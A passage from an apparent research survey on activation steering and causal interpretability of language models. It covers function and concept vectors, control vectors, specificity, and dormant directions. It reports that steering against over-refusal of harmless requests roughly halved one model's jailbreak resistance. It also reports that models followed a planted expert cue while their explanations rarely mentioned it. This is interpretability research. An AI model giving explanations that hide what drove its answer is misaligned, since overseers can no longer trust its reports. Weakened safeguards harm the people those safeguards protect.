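|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

As in this example, function vectors usually had larger effects when they came from the same format as the test prompts, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects across formats. The numbers for "salty" may be better than typical, because Opiełka and colleagues chose the strength and the number of heads using antonym prompts. They chose the settings with the best average over all formats, so neither vector's settings were tuned to a single format.

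### What a causal effect shows about abstraction

The antonym function vector has a large effect with the right content in open-ended English, but the results in other formats suggest that it represents something closer to "antonym, in this kind of prompt" than the general idea of an antonym. Even a very strong effect in one format is therefore poor evidence of an abstract representation.

In the French result, the vector still produced an antonym, but in the wrong language, since "su" and "dou" are apparently the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, which both mean sweet. The broader description "raises the probability of an antonym" would cover this result, but no description of that kind covers the multiple-choice result, because an opening bracket isn't an antonym.

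In the paper's title, "invariance" means that a head's output stays similar across formats. Woodward applies the term to causal relations, and in that sense the effects of the function-vector heads are fairly invariant. When Opiełka and colleagues took activations from one format and patched them into another, the most effective heads in Llama 3.1 70B were again mostly function-vector heads, and never the top concept-vector heads. A head can evidently keep its causal role while its output changes with the format. But the evidence is weak for multiple-choice prompts, where the best head raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.01 or 0.02, compared with 0.12 to 0.41 in open-ended prompts.

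Concept vectors also have causal effects. Steering with concept vectors from English prompts made the model answer Spanish prompts with the Spanish antonym, as expected of a general representation of "antonym". However, they did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the concept. They seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests, whereas function vectors can start a task without that suggestion. Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations, which their experiments do not distinguish. The concept heads might detect the task while the function heads carry it out, or the concept heads might belong to a backup circuit that ordinarily makes little difference.

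The formats may still have something in common even if their function vectors are perpendicular. Joshi and colleagues note about classifiers that a concept may occupy several dimensions, so directions found in different datasets can each capture part of it. Later layers might treat two perpendicular vectors as the same instruction.

### Thirty-six models

Most steering methods come from experiments on a few models. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these methods much more widely. It tried function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters, and DoLa on ten models.

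DoLa compares the model's final prediction with the prediction read from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has grown in between, without adding a vector. The method is based on the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually through the layers. On a test of truthful answers, DoLa raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. Accuracy did not change in five of the other models and fell in three. In several models, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rose suddenly at the same layer, so comparing layers could do little to separate them.

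A task vector is an activation recorded at one layer while the model reads a prompt with examples. The experimenter patches it into a prompt without examples to see whether the model does the task. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tested task vectors and function vectors on 11 tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and translation, and compared the resulting accuracy with the model's accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. Task vectors recovered at least 90% of that accuracy in 35% of model-task combinations. Function vectors did so in 20% with the usual settings, and in 52% after a search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads.

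The best settings varied widely. Function vectors are based on the idea that a few heads carry the task, but in Mistral 7B v0.3 the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half the total. Size, attention type and other architectural features did not explain which models responded.

Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues call all three methods extremely brittle. That seems fair for anyone hoping to control a new model without much tuning, but it is too harsh as a judgment of whether the vectors have effects, because recovering 90% of the accuracy achieved with real examples is a high standard. With the search, function vectors recovered at least half of that accuracy in 76% of combinations. These results are probably somewhat too high, though, because they are the best scores among many settings, with only 50 test words per task.

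### No mechanism, or a different one

When a method works in one model and fails in another, the second model may have no mechanism for the behaviour, or it may have one that the method doesn't reach. Woodward argues that explaining a system depends on how that system would respond to interventions, and that a claim about a neural circuit can be causal even if few other species have the circuit. This gives a reason not to count the failure as evidence against a causal claim about the first model. The failure does count against extending that claim to language models in general.

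In the experiments on 36 models, it is often clear that a model has some mechanism for a task because it performs the task correctly, such as naming capitals after five examples. But the model may lack the kind of mechanism that the method assumes, such as a small group of heads. The result for Mistral suggests that the task is spread over many heads, although a large group might also work just because it makes the added vector stronger or more accurate.

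Experiments that transfer a vector between models give more direct evidence. The easiest case is a pair of closely related models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors that improve mathematical reasoning between variants of the same model, such as Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version. Most swaps preserved some of the improvement, as one would expect if further training leaves the original directions largely intact.

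Steering vectors need to be translated before they can be used in an unrelated model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used ordinary text to fit a linear map that predicts one model's activations from another's, and applied it to steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment. Between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the translated vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors when both disturbed unrelated text equally. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) also found that translated vectors kept much of their effectiveness.

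The maps were fitted without the labelled examples, so these results are hard to explain if each vector exploits a quirk of one network. The models probably share some of the relevant structure. But a map carries over any unintended content in the vector, so successful transfer doesn't show that the vector represents truthfulness.

The losses are harder to interpret than the successes. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred classifiers between the same models, the classifiers kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, so the models may be more alike in how a concept can be read from their activations than in how it can be changed. However, the maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variation in activations on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 48% to 70% on ordinary text. A translated vector could therefore fail because the map is inaccurate, even if both models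 have the same mechanism.

If steering fails in the second model, a researcher can tell the explanations apart by checking whether the model shows the behaviour without steering, building a vector from its own activations, and searching its layers. The first check is impossible for injected thoughts, because there is nothing to detect until someone injects a concept. If the second model never reports an injected concept, there is no unsteered behaviour to show that it has a mechanism for doing so, and it is a serious possibility that it has none.

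## Whether the effect depends on the intended content

A steering effect can hold in every prompt format, language and model without depending on the content the vector is named for. A random vector might produce the same effect in all of them. Claim 2 therefore needs evidence of specificity. Woodward describes two ways a cause can be specific. It can affect one thing and few others, or its different values can have different effects.

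### Side effects

John Locke observed that pounding an almond changes both its colour and its taste. Pounding is therefore a poor way to find out what effects the colour has. A steering vector that changes many behaviours at once has the same drawback. If an honesty vector also makes answers longer and more formal, a judge may rate them as more honest because of their length and formality.

Some models refuse harmless requests, such as one asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four such models to refuse fewer of these requests and looked for side effects. They checked whether the models kept their general abilities, still refused harmful requests, and still refused them when a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards) came first.

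Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a difference-of-means vector raised the share of harmless requests it answered from 84% to 92%. Its safety score on harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.93, but with jailbreaks it fell from 0.55 to 0.27. Most earlier work would have missed the drop under jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 methods and benchmarks and found that eight included a check of fluency or general ability, two checked closely related behaviour, and none checked that behaviour under attack.

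Side effects don't refute claim 2. A model's judgement that a request is harmful may affect both its ordinary refusals and its resistance to jailbreaks, so a vector that changed only this judgement would change both. Testing whether a different vector would have had a different effect is more informative than looking for side effects.

### Switches and dials

A radio's power switch and tuning dial both affect what the listener hears, but the dial gives much finer control because it determines which station plays, while the switch determines only whether there is any sound. *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* (Weber 2017) quotes Woodward's full definition of this finer influence. Roughly, a cause has it when many of its states each lead to one state of the effect, not too many of them lead to the same one, and together they cover most states of the effect. DNA has this kind of influence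 over RNA, because each DNA sequence gives a different RNA sequence.

Injecting any concept vector could make the model report that it notices something unusual. Alternatively, the content of the report could depend on the concept, so that the ocean vector makes the model report an ocean and the bread vector makes it report bread.

A detailed output is not evidence that the intervention controls its details. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) discusses proteins whose mere presence can trigger the formation of an entire body part. Biologists say that such a protein permits the process rather than instructing it. Similarly, a vector might trigger a long, carefully argued refusal whose details all come from the rest of the network.

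### Measuring influence in bits

Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a way to measure how dial-like a cause is. They use mutual information, which is the amount that knowing the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect:

I(C; E) = H(E) − H(E | C)

Here C is the value the experimenter gives the cause, and E is the resulting effect. H(E) is the entropy of the effect, −Σ p log₂ p over its possible values, and H(E | C) is the average entropy that remains once C is known. For example, four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits.

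Suppose a researcher injects the concepts ocean, bread, justice and winter equally often and records which one the model names:

| The model's answers | Correct | H(E) | H(E given C) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the injected concept | 100% | 2 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Always "ocean" | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| The injected concept 70% of the time, each of the others 10% | 70% | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 bits |
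| The injected concept 20% of the time, otherwise "nothing" | 20% | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.40 bits |

The model that always answers "ocean" is right more often than the model in the last row, but its answers carry no information about the injection. The last row resembles the one-in-five result for injected thoughts, and its 0.40 bits come entirely from the trials where the model names something.

Griffiths and colleagues show that a cause's specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over its values. Suppose the network correctly names every concept the researcher injects. If the researcher injects "ocean" on 97% of trials and each of three other concepts on 1%, the specificity is 0.24 bits. With 50 equally frequent concepts, it is 5.6 bits. The network could be the same in both experiments, so these numbers are comparable only between experiments that inject the same concepts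 with the same frequencies.

Mutual information also doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. A model that always gave a different wrong word for each injected word, such as "bread" for ocean and "justice" for bread, would score the full 2 bits. Small samples inflate the measure. If a model picked one of the four words at random, the score from 40 trials would average about 0.16 bits. Shuffling the answers across the injections many times and recomputing the score each time gives an estimate of this inflation.

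### Why specificity doesn't pick out the mechanism

Weber objects that fine-grained influence is too common to single out the causes biologists care about. Cells build proteins by reading messenger RNA, using adaptor molecules (transfer RNA) that match each three-letter "word" of the message to an amino acid. Changing the message changes the protein, but repeatedly swapping the adaptors while keeping the same message could, in principle, also produce almost any protein of that length. The adaptors are therefore about as specific as the message, although biologists say that only the message encodes the protein.

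The same is true of a neural network. An experimenter could inject the same vector every time and make the model print any word she likes by rearranging the rows of the output matrix. The matrix therefore has as much fine-grained influence over the printed word as the vector does, but this doesn't show that the matrix detects concepts. A high specificity score supports claim 2 but doesn't identify the components in claim 4.

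Weber's *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* (2017) replies to difficulties that Griffiths and colleagues had raised for attempts to rank genes above other causes. His solution is to count only biologically normal interventions, meaning changes that natural processes such as mutation could also cause and that the cell or organism would survive. He argues that genes are the most specific causes of proteins if we consider only such changes. The corresponding restriction for a neural network would allow only activations that the network could produce by itself, which is the subject of claim 3.

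### Choosing a control vector

Most steering experiments measure specificity more simply, by subtraction:

specificity = effect of the target vector − effect of the control vector

The experimenter measures both effects on the same inputs, at the same layer and strength. The result depends on the choice of control. The table lists five, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Control | Explanation it tests | What could still explain the effect |
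|---|---|---|
| No vector | The model would have given this output anyway | Any disturbance has this effect |
| Random vector of the same length | Any disturbance of this size has the effect | The network responds more to directions in which its activations ordinarily vary |
| Random vector matched to the activations' covariance | Any direction of ordinary variation has the effect | Any vector for a meaningful concept has the effect |
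| Vector for another concept | Any concept vector has the effect | The procedure finds an effective direction in these data whatever the labels |
| Vector fitted by the same procedure to shuffled labels | The procedure has this effect without the right labels | Some other feature always accompanies the concept |

The covariance describes how much the numbers in an activation vary and which of them vary together. An activation has thousands of dimensions but varies much more in some directions than in others. A random vector drawn without regard to covariance points mostly in directions of little variation, which may be why it has little effect on the network. Drawing the random vector from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations rules out this explanation.

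This order is only approximate. For a difference of means, shuffling the prompts between the positive and negative sets gives nearly the same kind of vector as matching the covariance, because the difference between two random groups varies in the same directions as the activations. Shuffling is a stricter test than matching the covariance when the fitting procedure is more complex.

Shuffling also can't expose a confound. If the honest prompts are all longer, as in the earlier example, shuffling breaks the labels' connection with length as well as with honesty, so a vector that works only through length will still have a larger effect than its shuffled control. A vector for another concept would reveal the problem if its positive prompts were longer by the same amount.

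### A direction that beat one control and failed another

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gives a detailed example of how the choice of control can change the conclusion. He tested whether a model, when explaining its answer, uses the information that led to it. He added a cue to each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, a sentence saying that an expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, the cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

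A model could use the cue in composing an explanation without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh examined the activations. For each pair of options, he estimated the direction in which the activation moves when the expert names one option instead of the other. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions predicted the movement on new questions with an R² of 0.95. He then erased the part of the activation that lay along the direction:

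h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here v has length 1, and h · v is how far h extends along v. He made this change at the last token before the model's answer. He then measured how far the probabilities for the first word of the explanation moved towards what they would have been if the expert had named the other option. A score of 1 means the edit had as much effect as changing the cue itself.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the cue direction had a score of 0.0028 (95% interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), or 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. This was the largest effect of any cue direction in the study. Directions fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it, although the cue direction looked specific when compared with covariance-matched vectors, which had a small effect in the opposite direction.

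The cue direction failed the test Eftekharizadeh had set in advance, which required a control to reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval. Some of the effect may still be specific to that direction, because it scored higher than all three shuffled versions, and the interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the three comparisons.

The shuffled control may also be too strict. Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels but kept the measured differences between cues, so each shuffled direction is a random mixture of real differences. Erasing one probably also removes some information about the cue. The result is good evidence that the effect depends little on having the right pair of options, but weaker evidence that the cue's content is irrelevant. Eftekharizadeh calls the comparison a stress test and doesn't claim that it isolates the cue's identity.

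The other two models showed little effect to check against the controls. In Qwen3-1.7B, the cue direction had no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, one kind of edit had an effect of about 0.0001, which was distinguishable from zero but negligible.

Eftekharizadeh also tried patching activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. The score was 0.194 with these activations and 0.189 with activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option. The effect came from a mismatch between token positions. After he corrected it, the difference between the two scores was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Any patching experiment can control for this by repeating the patch with activations that carry different content and counting only the difference in score.

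### The one result that passed

Eftekharizadeh later tested a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, under the same rules, and this time one result passed. It came from replacing the part of the activation along the cue direction with the value it takes when the expert names the other option, rather than erasing it. The score was 0.00047, with an interval from 0.00020 to 0.00075, and the shuffled directions reproduced only 16% to 23% of it.

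He then checked how much each edit had changed the activation. Erasing or replacing components along vectors of equal length can change the activation by different amounts. For example, if the activation is (1, 1, 3), erasing along (0, 0, 1) removes 3, but erasing along (1, 0, 0) removes only 1. In the result that passed, the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the shuffled directions and about twelve times as large as those along the covariance-matched ones.

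This difference in size could explain the pass. If the effect grows in proportion to the size of the edit, shuffled edits as large as the cue edits would have reproduced roughly 40% to 65% of the effect, and the result would probably have failed. A size difference does not explain the failure in Llama-3.2-3B, where the two kinds of edit were about equally large. Ordinary steering avoids the problem because αv has the same length for every activation.

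None of the controls address another possible explanation for the pass. The models always had to explain the same answer, so changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with that answer. The effect may therefore depend on agreement rather than on which option the expert named.

### Why a failed control means "not established"

For Eftekharizadeh, a pass is necessary but not sufficient for claiming that the explanation uses the cue. The edits must also be of comparable size, and the comparison must vary only the content in question. A failure means that the claim is "not established" for that intervention, location, strength and measurement, not that the explanation ignores the cue.

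His own experiment shows why this caution is justified. He chose the layer where the cue was easiest to predict, which was layer 2 or 3 in every model, but the earlier comparisons of reading and steering showed that the network may use the information at a different layer. He also edited only one token position and left the sentence about the expert in the prompt, so attention could still carry the cue from that sentence to the explanation. This may be why even the largest effect was so small. The explanation might also depend on the cue in a form that no single direction captures.

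The same rule applies to steering. If a refusal vector and its shuffled control produce equally many refusals, the experiment does not establish claim 2, but a test at a lower strength or a different layer might still show that the refusal vector carries information about refusal.

### Steering by choosing experts

Researchers can also test specificity by comparing many concepts. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) does this in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The paper's main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses 8 of 128 experts in each layer.

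To steer towards a concept, they found the expert in each layer that most often processed the concept's words. They then raised these experts' router scores in 16 middle layers while the model continued neutral prompts such as "Let me tell you about". They chose the experts using Chinese words but measured the probability of English ones, so the model could not succeed by repeating the Chinese words.

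Compared with randomly chosen experts, the religion experts made English religion words 7.1 times as likely, and the money experts made money words 3.6 times as likely. Of seven other concepts, law showed a weak effect and the other six showed no reliable effect. Neither the rarity of a concept's words nor the distinctiveness of their vectors explained the differences between concepts.

Athmaram and colleagues then promoted each concept's experts and measured how the log-odds of all nine concepts' words changed relative to random experts. The religion experts raised religion words the most, by 2.59, and the money experts raised money words the most, by 1.16. The effects were less specific for weaker concepts. The law experts raised religion words by 0.70 and law words by 0.55, and the nature experts raised religion words by 1.67 but lowered nature words by 0.40.

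The religion experts multiplied the odds of religion words by about 13 compared with random experts, but by only about 2.5 compared with the nature experts (a log-odds difference of 2.59 − 1.67 = 0.92). Religion words seem to become more likely under several changes in routing, so a comparison with random experts alone overstates how much the effect depends on religious content.

Athmaram and colleagues conclude that the concepts that steer most strongly also steer most specifically. The measure partly produces this pattern, because a concept with almost no effect on its own words can easily have a larger effect on other words. Only two concepts were strongly steerable, which is too few to establish a general rule. Still, the pattern suggests that a strong effect need not come from a general disturbance.

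Further controls support this for religion. Other experts that the model used about as often as the religion experts, or whose outputs were about as large, did not reproduce the effect. When Athmaram and colleagues increased the weight the model gave to the religion experts, the probability of religion words rose, whereas random experts never raised it above its unsteered level.

However, the effect barely changed the generated text. The probability of religion words rose only from about 0.1% to 0.8%, and the money experts did not make the model write about money more often than random experts did. An experimenter who read only the text would have concluded that steering towards money had failed.

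The steering also gave the chosen experts a weight of about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for an expert that the router ranks first without steering. To see whether the model relies on these experts in ordinary use, Athmaram and colleagues removed one religion expert at a single layer where the router had selected it. The probability of religion words fell by 0.09 percentage points more than when they removed a comparable expert, but the interval for this difference ran from a fall of 0.43 to a rise of 0.24. Other experts may have compensated for the missing one. By Eftekharizadeh's rule, the evidence does not establish that the model ordinarily uses these experts for religion, even though forcing it to use them has an effect that depends on their content.

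## Whether steering recreates a state the network produces itself

A steering effect can depend on the right content and still not support claim 3, that activations with this content have the same influence when the network produces them itself. One reason is that the vector may affect the output by a side route that bypasses the variable the experimenter meant to change. Suppose a refusal vector is meant to make a model classify requests as harmful. If it instead directly raises the probability of the word "Sorry", the model will refuse more often even though its classifications haven't changed. This violates Woodward's requirement that an intervention change the outcome only through its target.

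The vector may also push the activation to a value that no ordinary input would produce. If the target is the activation itself, the intervention still meets Woodward's requirement, but the experiment shows how the network responds outside normal use. Similarly, you learn little about how a spring behaves under ordinary loads by stretching it until it deforms. The two problems often occur together, because an unusual activation can activate a path that is normally inactive.

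### A precedent from neuroscience

Briefly silencing a brain area can impair a skill that the animal can perform without that area. Neuroscientists can therefore be wrong when they infer, as they often do, that a silenced area is responsible for whatever the animal can no longer do. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected a drug that silences neurons into the motor cortex of five rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The rats became much worse at the task. Yet rats that had permanently lost their motor cortex could still do it when tested 5 to 10 days later. One rat that underwent both procedures failed under the drug but performed normally ten days after the lesion.

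In zebra finches, a brain area called Nif sends input to another area, HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. When researchers temporarily silenced Nif, the birds' songs became as unstructured as those of young birds just starting to learn. But birds that had lost Nif permanently sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. Activity in HVC changed sharply after the loss of Nif and recovered over the next few days, along with the song. Silencing Nif apparently disrupted the song because it deprived HVC of its usual input, not because Nif stored the song. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* also reports that silencing one patch of cortex had mixed effects on distant neurons.

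Recovery could also happen because another area takes over. *Methods matter* describes two brain areas that can each trigger eye movements. Removing either one causes only a temporary impairment, but removing both causes a lasting one. The HVC recordings make this explanation less likely for the birds. It is harder to exclude for the rats, because nobody had mapped the circuits behind their skill.

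Ablating part of a neural network resembles the brief silencing more than the permanent lesion. The later layers lose an input they ordinarily receive, and because the weights are fixed, they never recover the way HVC did. They may therefore fail at a task that doesn't normally use the ablated component's information. Mean ablation reduces this risk, since later layers still receive roughly their usual level of input.

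### A direction that is dormant on ordinary input

Patching can also make a component look important when it ordinarily does nothing for the task. Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 on every ordinary input, but changing it would change the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

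Let prompt A give the activation (1, 0) and prompt B give (−1, 0), and let the output equal the second number. Patching from A into B along a direction v of length 1 replaces only the part of B's activation that lies along v:

patched B = B + (A · v − B · v)v

For the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, the difference in brackets is √2, so the patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

| Patch from A into B | B's activation afterwards | Output |
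|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First number only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch changes the output. The diagonal direction distinguishes the prompts because of its disconnected half, and it affects the output because of its dormant half. An experimenter who tested only this direction might conclude that the component carries the difference between the prompts to the output, although the component ordinarily contributes nothing.

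A difference of means avoids the problem in this example. It equals (2, 0), which has no dormant part, so adding it does nothing. The danger is greater when researchers choose a direction for its effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, uses gradient descent to learn a direction that changes the output in a chosen way when patched.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads but contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, each meant to make the model behave as if the names had swapped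 places. They tested both directions on new names and sentences.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

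In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. This matches the two-number example. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. No direction there is disconnected from everything later, so Makelov and colleagues defined the connected part as the part that can influence the main name-copying heads.

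They also used the idea to explain why editing a fact works even in layers where tracing finds no sign of it, as Hase and colleagues had found. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, they could closely imitate such an edit by intervening on a single direction of the MLP's activation. Once they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant path, even if the layer doesn't store the fact.

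### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call such results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. Ordinary activations vary in many directions that the next weights map to zero, so even a good direction can have a disconnected part. In GPT-2 Small's MLPs, at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected in this sense.

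Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, using a small network from the original paper. The network copies its input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, so the third number carries the signal. When they removed the disconnected part of the third number's direction and patched along what remained from x = 5 into x = 1, the output rose only to 1.8 instead of 5. The direction therefore failed the test, even though everyone agrees it is the right one.

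This counterexample depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the direction after they remove its disconnected part, which shortens it from length 1 to about 0.45. The patching formula requires length 1, and when the direction is rescaled to that length, the output rises to 5 and the direction passes. They say that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. However, the misleading direction also passes after rescaling, because the connected parts of all directions in this network differ only in length. The example can't show whether the test works in larger networks.

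Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is better. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of trials, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that a component can matter without changing the answer by itself, since three components with effects of this size would change it together. Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment on facts because it learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction might simply produce the desired answer.

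Makelov and colleagues concede that calling an effect an illusion requires a true explanation to compare it with, and that this is difficult to define. The MLP might contain two directions that both carry the order of the names but normally cancel out, and patching one would stop them from cancelling. They think this is less likely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This is good evidence that such a direction can be found even if the MLP has learned nothing about names.

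The dispute over the label matters little for claim 3. The patch produces a combination of activations that ordinary inputs do not, whether it activates a dormant direction or separates two directions that normally cancel. Patching the whole component is a simple check for this, and here it showed that the MLP's natural activations do not have the effect of the learned direction.

### When unnatural activations mislead

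Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that interventions often produce unnatural activations, even when each coordinate is copied from a natural activation. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also tested three common methods, including patching with mean differences, and found that all three produced activations that differed more from natural ones than natural ones did from each other.

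Such a difference can be harmless. If the next weights map the change to zero, the rest of the network behaves exactly as before. If later layers depend only on whether a number is positive, changing it from 2 to 5 is also harmless, even if the network never produces a 5 itself.

A small network shows how a difference of means can mislead. Its activation has four numbers, which feed three units, and the network outputs A if the units' total is above zero and B otherwise. Each output has two natural activations. Subtracting the mean activation for B from the mean for A gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

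| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B1 with steering | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B2 with steering | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering changes both B answers to A, a success rate of 100%. But on B1 it works through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, and on B2 through unit 1, which the network also uses for A1. One vector can therefore have the same effect on two inputs through different parts of the network, and one of those parts may have no role in ordinary operation.

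Grant and colleagues suggest moving a steered activation to the nearest point among or between the natural A activations and checking whether the effect survives. In their example it doesn't, which they take to confirm that the effect came from the unnatural activation. But the check is too strict here. The nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the mean of A1 and A2, and the network outputs B there too. The check therefore also eliminates the effect on B2, even though that effect went through an ordinary unit. Looking at which units become active is more informative.

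An unnatural activation can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal can produce a third answer, C. The signal must be at least 1 to do this without steering, but only above 0.75 when B1 is steered. An experimenter who tested only signals of 0.75 or weaker would miss this effect.

Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. None of this threatens claim 1, since the vector does change the output, but it does threaten claim 3, which is about natural activations. Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS that keeps altered activations close to natural ones with the same content. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the activations closer without reducing accuracy. In a small artificial task, the penalty also helped the learned directions work on new classes. But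 they acknowledge that bringing activations closer doesn't guarantee that the intervention avoids hidden paths, and they have no general method for telling harmful differences from harmless ones.

### Steering at the size of a natural change

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sharply distinguishes steering from patching with activations from other inputs. Steering can change parts of the activation that have the same value for every possible input. An analysis based on steering may therefore show how to control the network's reasoning, but not how the network reasons. This distinction seems too strict for a vector that keeps the activation within its ordinary range, so it helps to compare the vector with the changes that occur naturally.

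Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, did this for function vectors, the sums of attention-head outputs described earlier. They used Qwen2.5-7B to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama 3.1 8B to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt had a correct version, with ten examples of the task, and a shuffled version, which paired the same inputs with the wrong outputs. They aimed to make the model do the task despite the shuffled examples.

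If steering recreates the model's natural state at the chosen layer, copying the activation from the correct prompt at that layer should work, and so should the function vector when scaled to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts. Shih and colleagues tested both interventions on 64 new prompts per model. They measured how much each one raised the log-odds of the right answer over an alternative, relative to the gain from copying the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one. This reference patch made both models favour the right answer on every prompt.

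| Intervention at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation, all remaining layers | 1 | 1 |
| Correct activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |

Both predictions failed. At full size, the vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect.

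The choice of layer explains some of this gap. Shih and colleagues added the vectors after blocks 7 and 8, but the vectors came entirely from heads in later layers. In an ordinary run, those heads have not yet contributed anything at that point, so the small natural change there is unsurprising. The vectors might supply early what the heads would normally supply later. But the steering strengths were 15 and 10, so the vectors were still many times larger than the heads' average contribution.

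Shih and colleagues also compared each function vector with other vectors of the same length. In Llama, none of the others had an effect above 0.085, so the effect depended strongly on the vector's direction. In Qwen, the vector for a different task had an effect of 0.665, larger than that of the intended vector, and a random vector had an effect of 0.175. The Llama result supports claim 2 but not claim 3, while in Qwen even claim 2 is doubtful. The tasks and layers differed between the two experiments, so this isn't necessarily a general difference between the models.

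The models apparently continued to depend on the unnatural vector rather than converting it into a natural task state within a few layers. If they had converted it, the effect should have survived when the experimenter subtracted the vector soon after adding it. In 14 tests across the two models, the effect did not survive. Much of it remained only when the experimenter subtracted the vector late, between blocks 18 and 25.

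These experiments show that a vector can be effective and specific without restoring the natural activation at the layer where the experimenter adds it. They don't exclude a natural task state at another layer or token, or one spread over several. The patch changed only the last token, and Shih and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which steering worked well.

### What a later operation does with the edited value

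Shih and colleagues also found an edit that does seem to change a state the model uses. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. Each move keeps or flips this bit, depending on the rest of the state.

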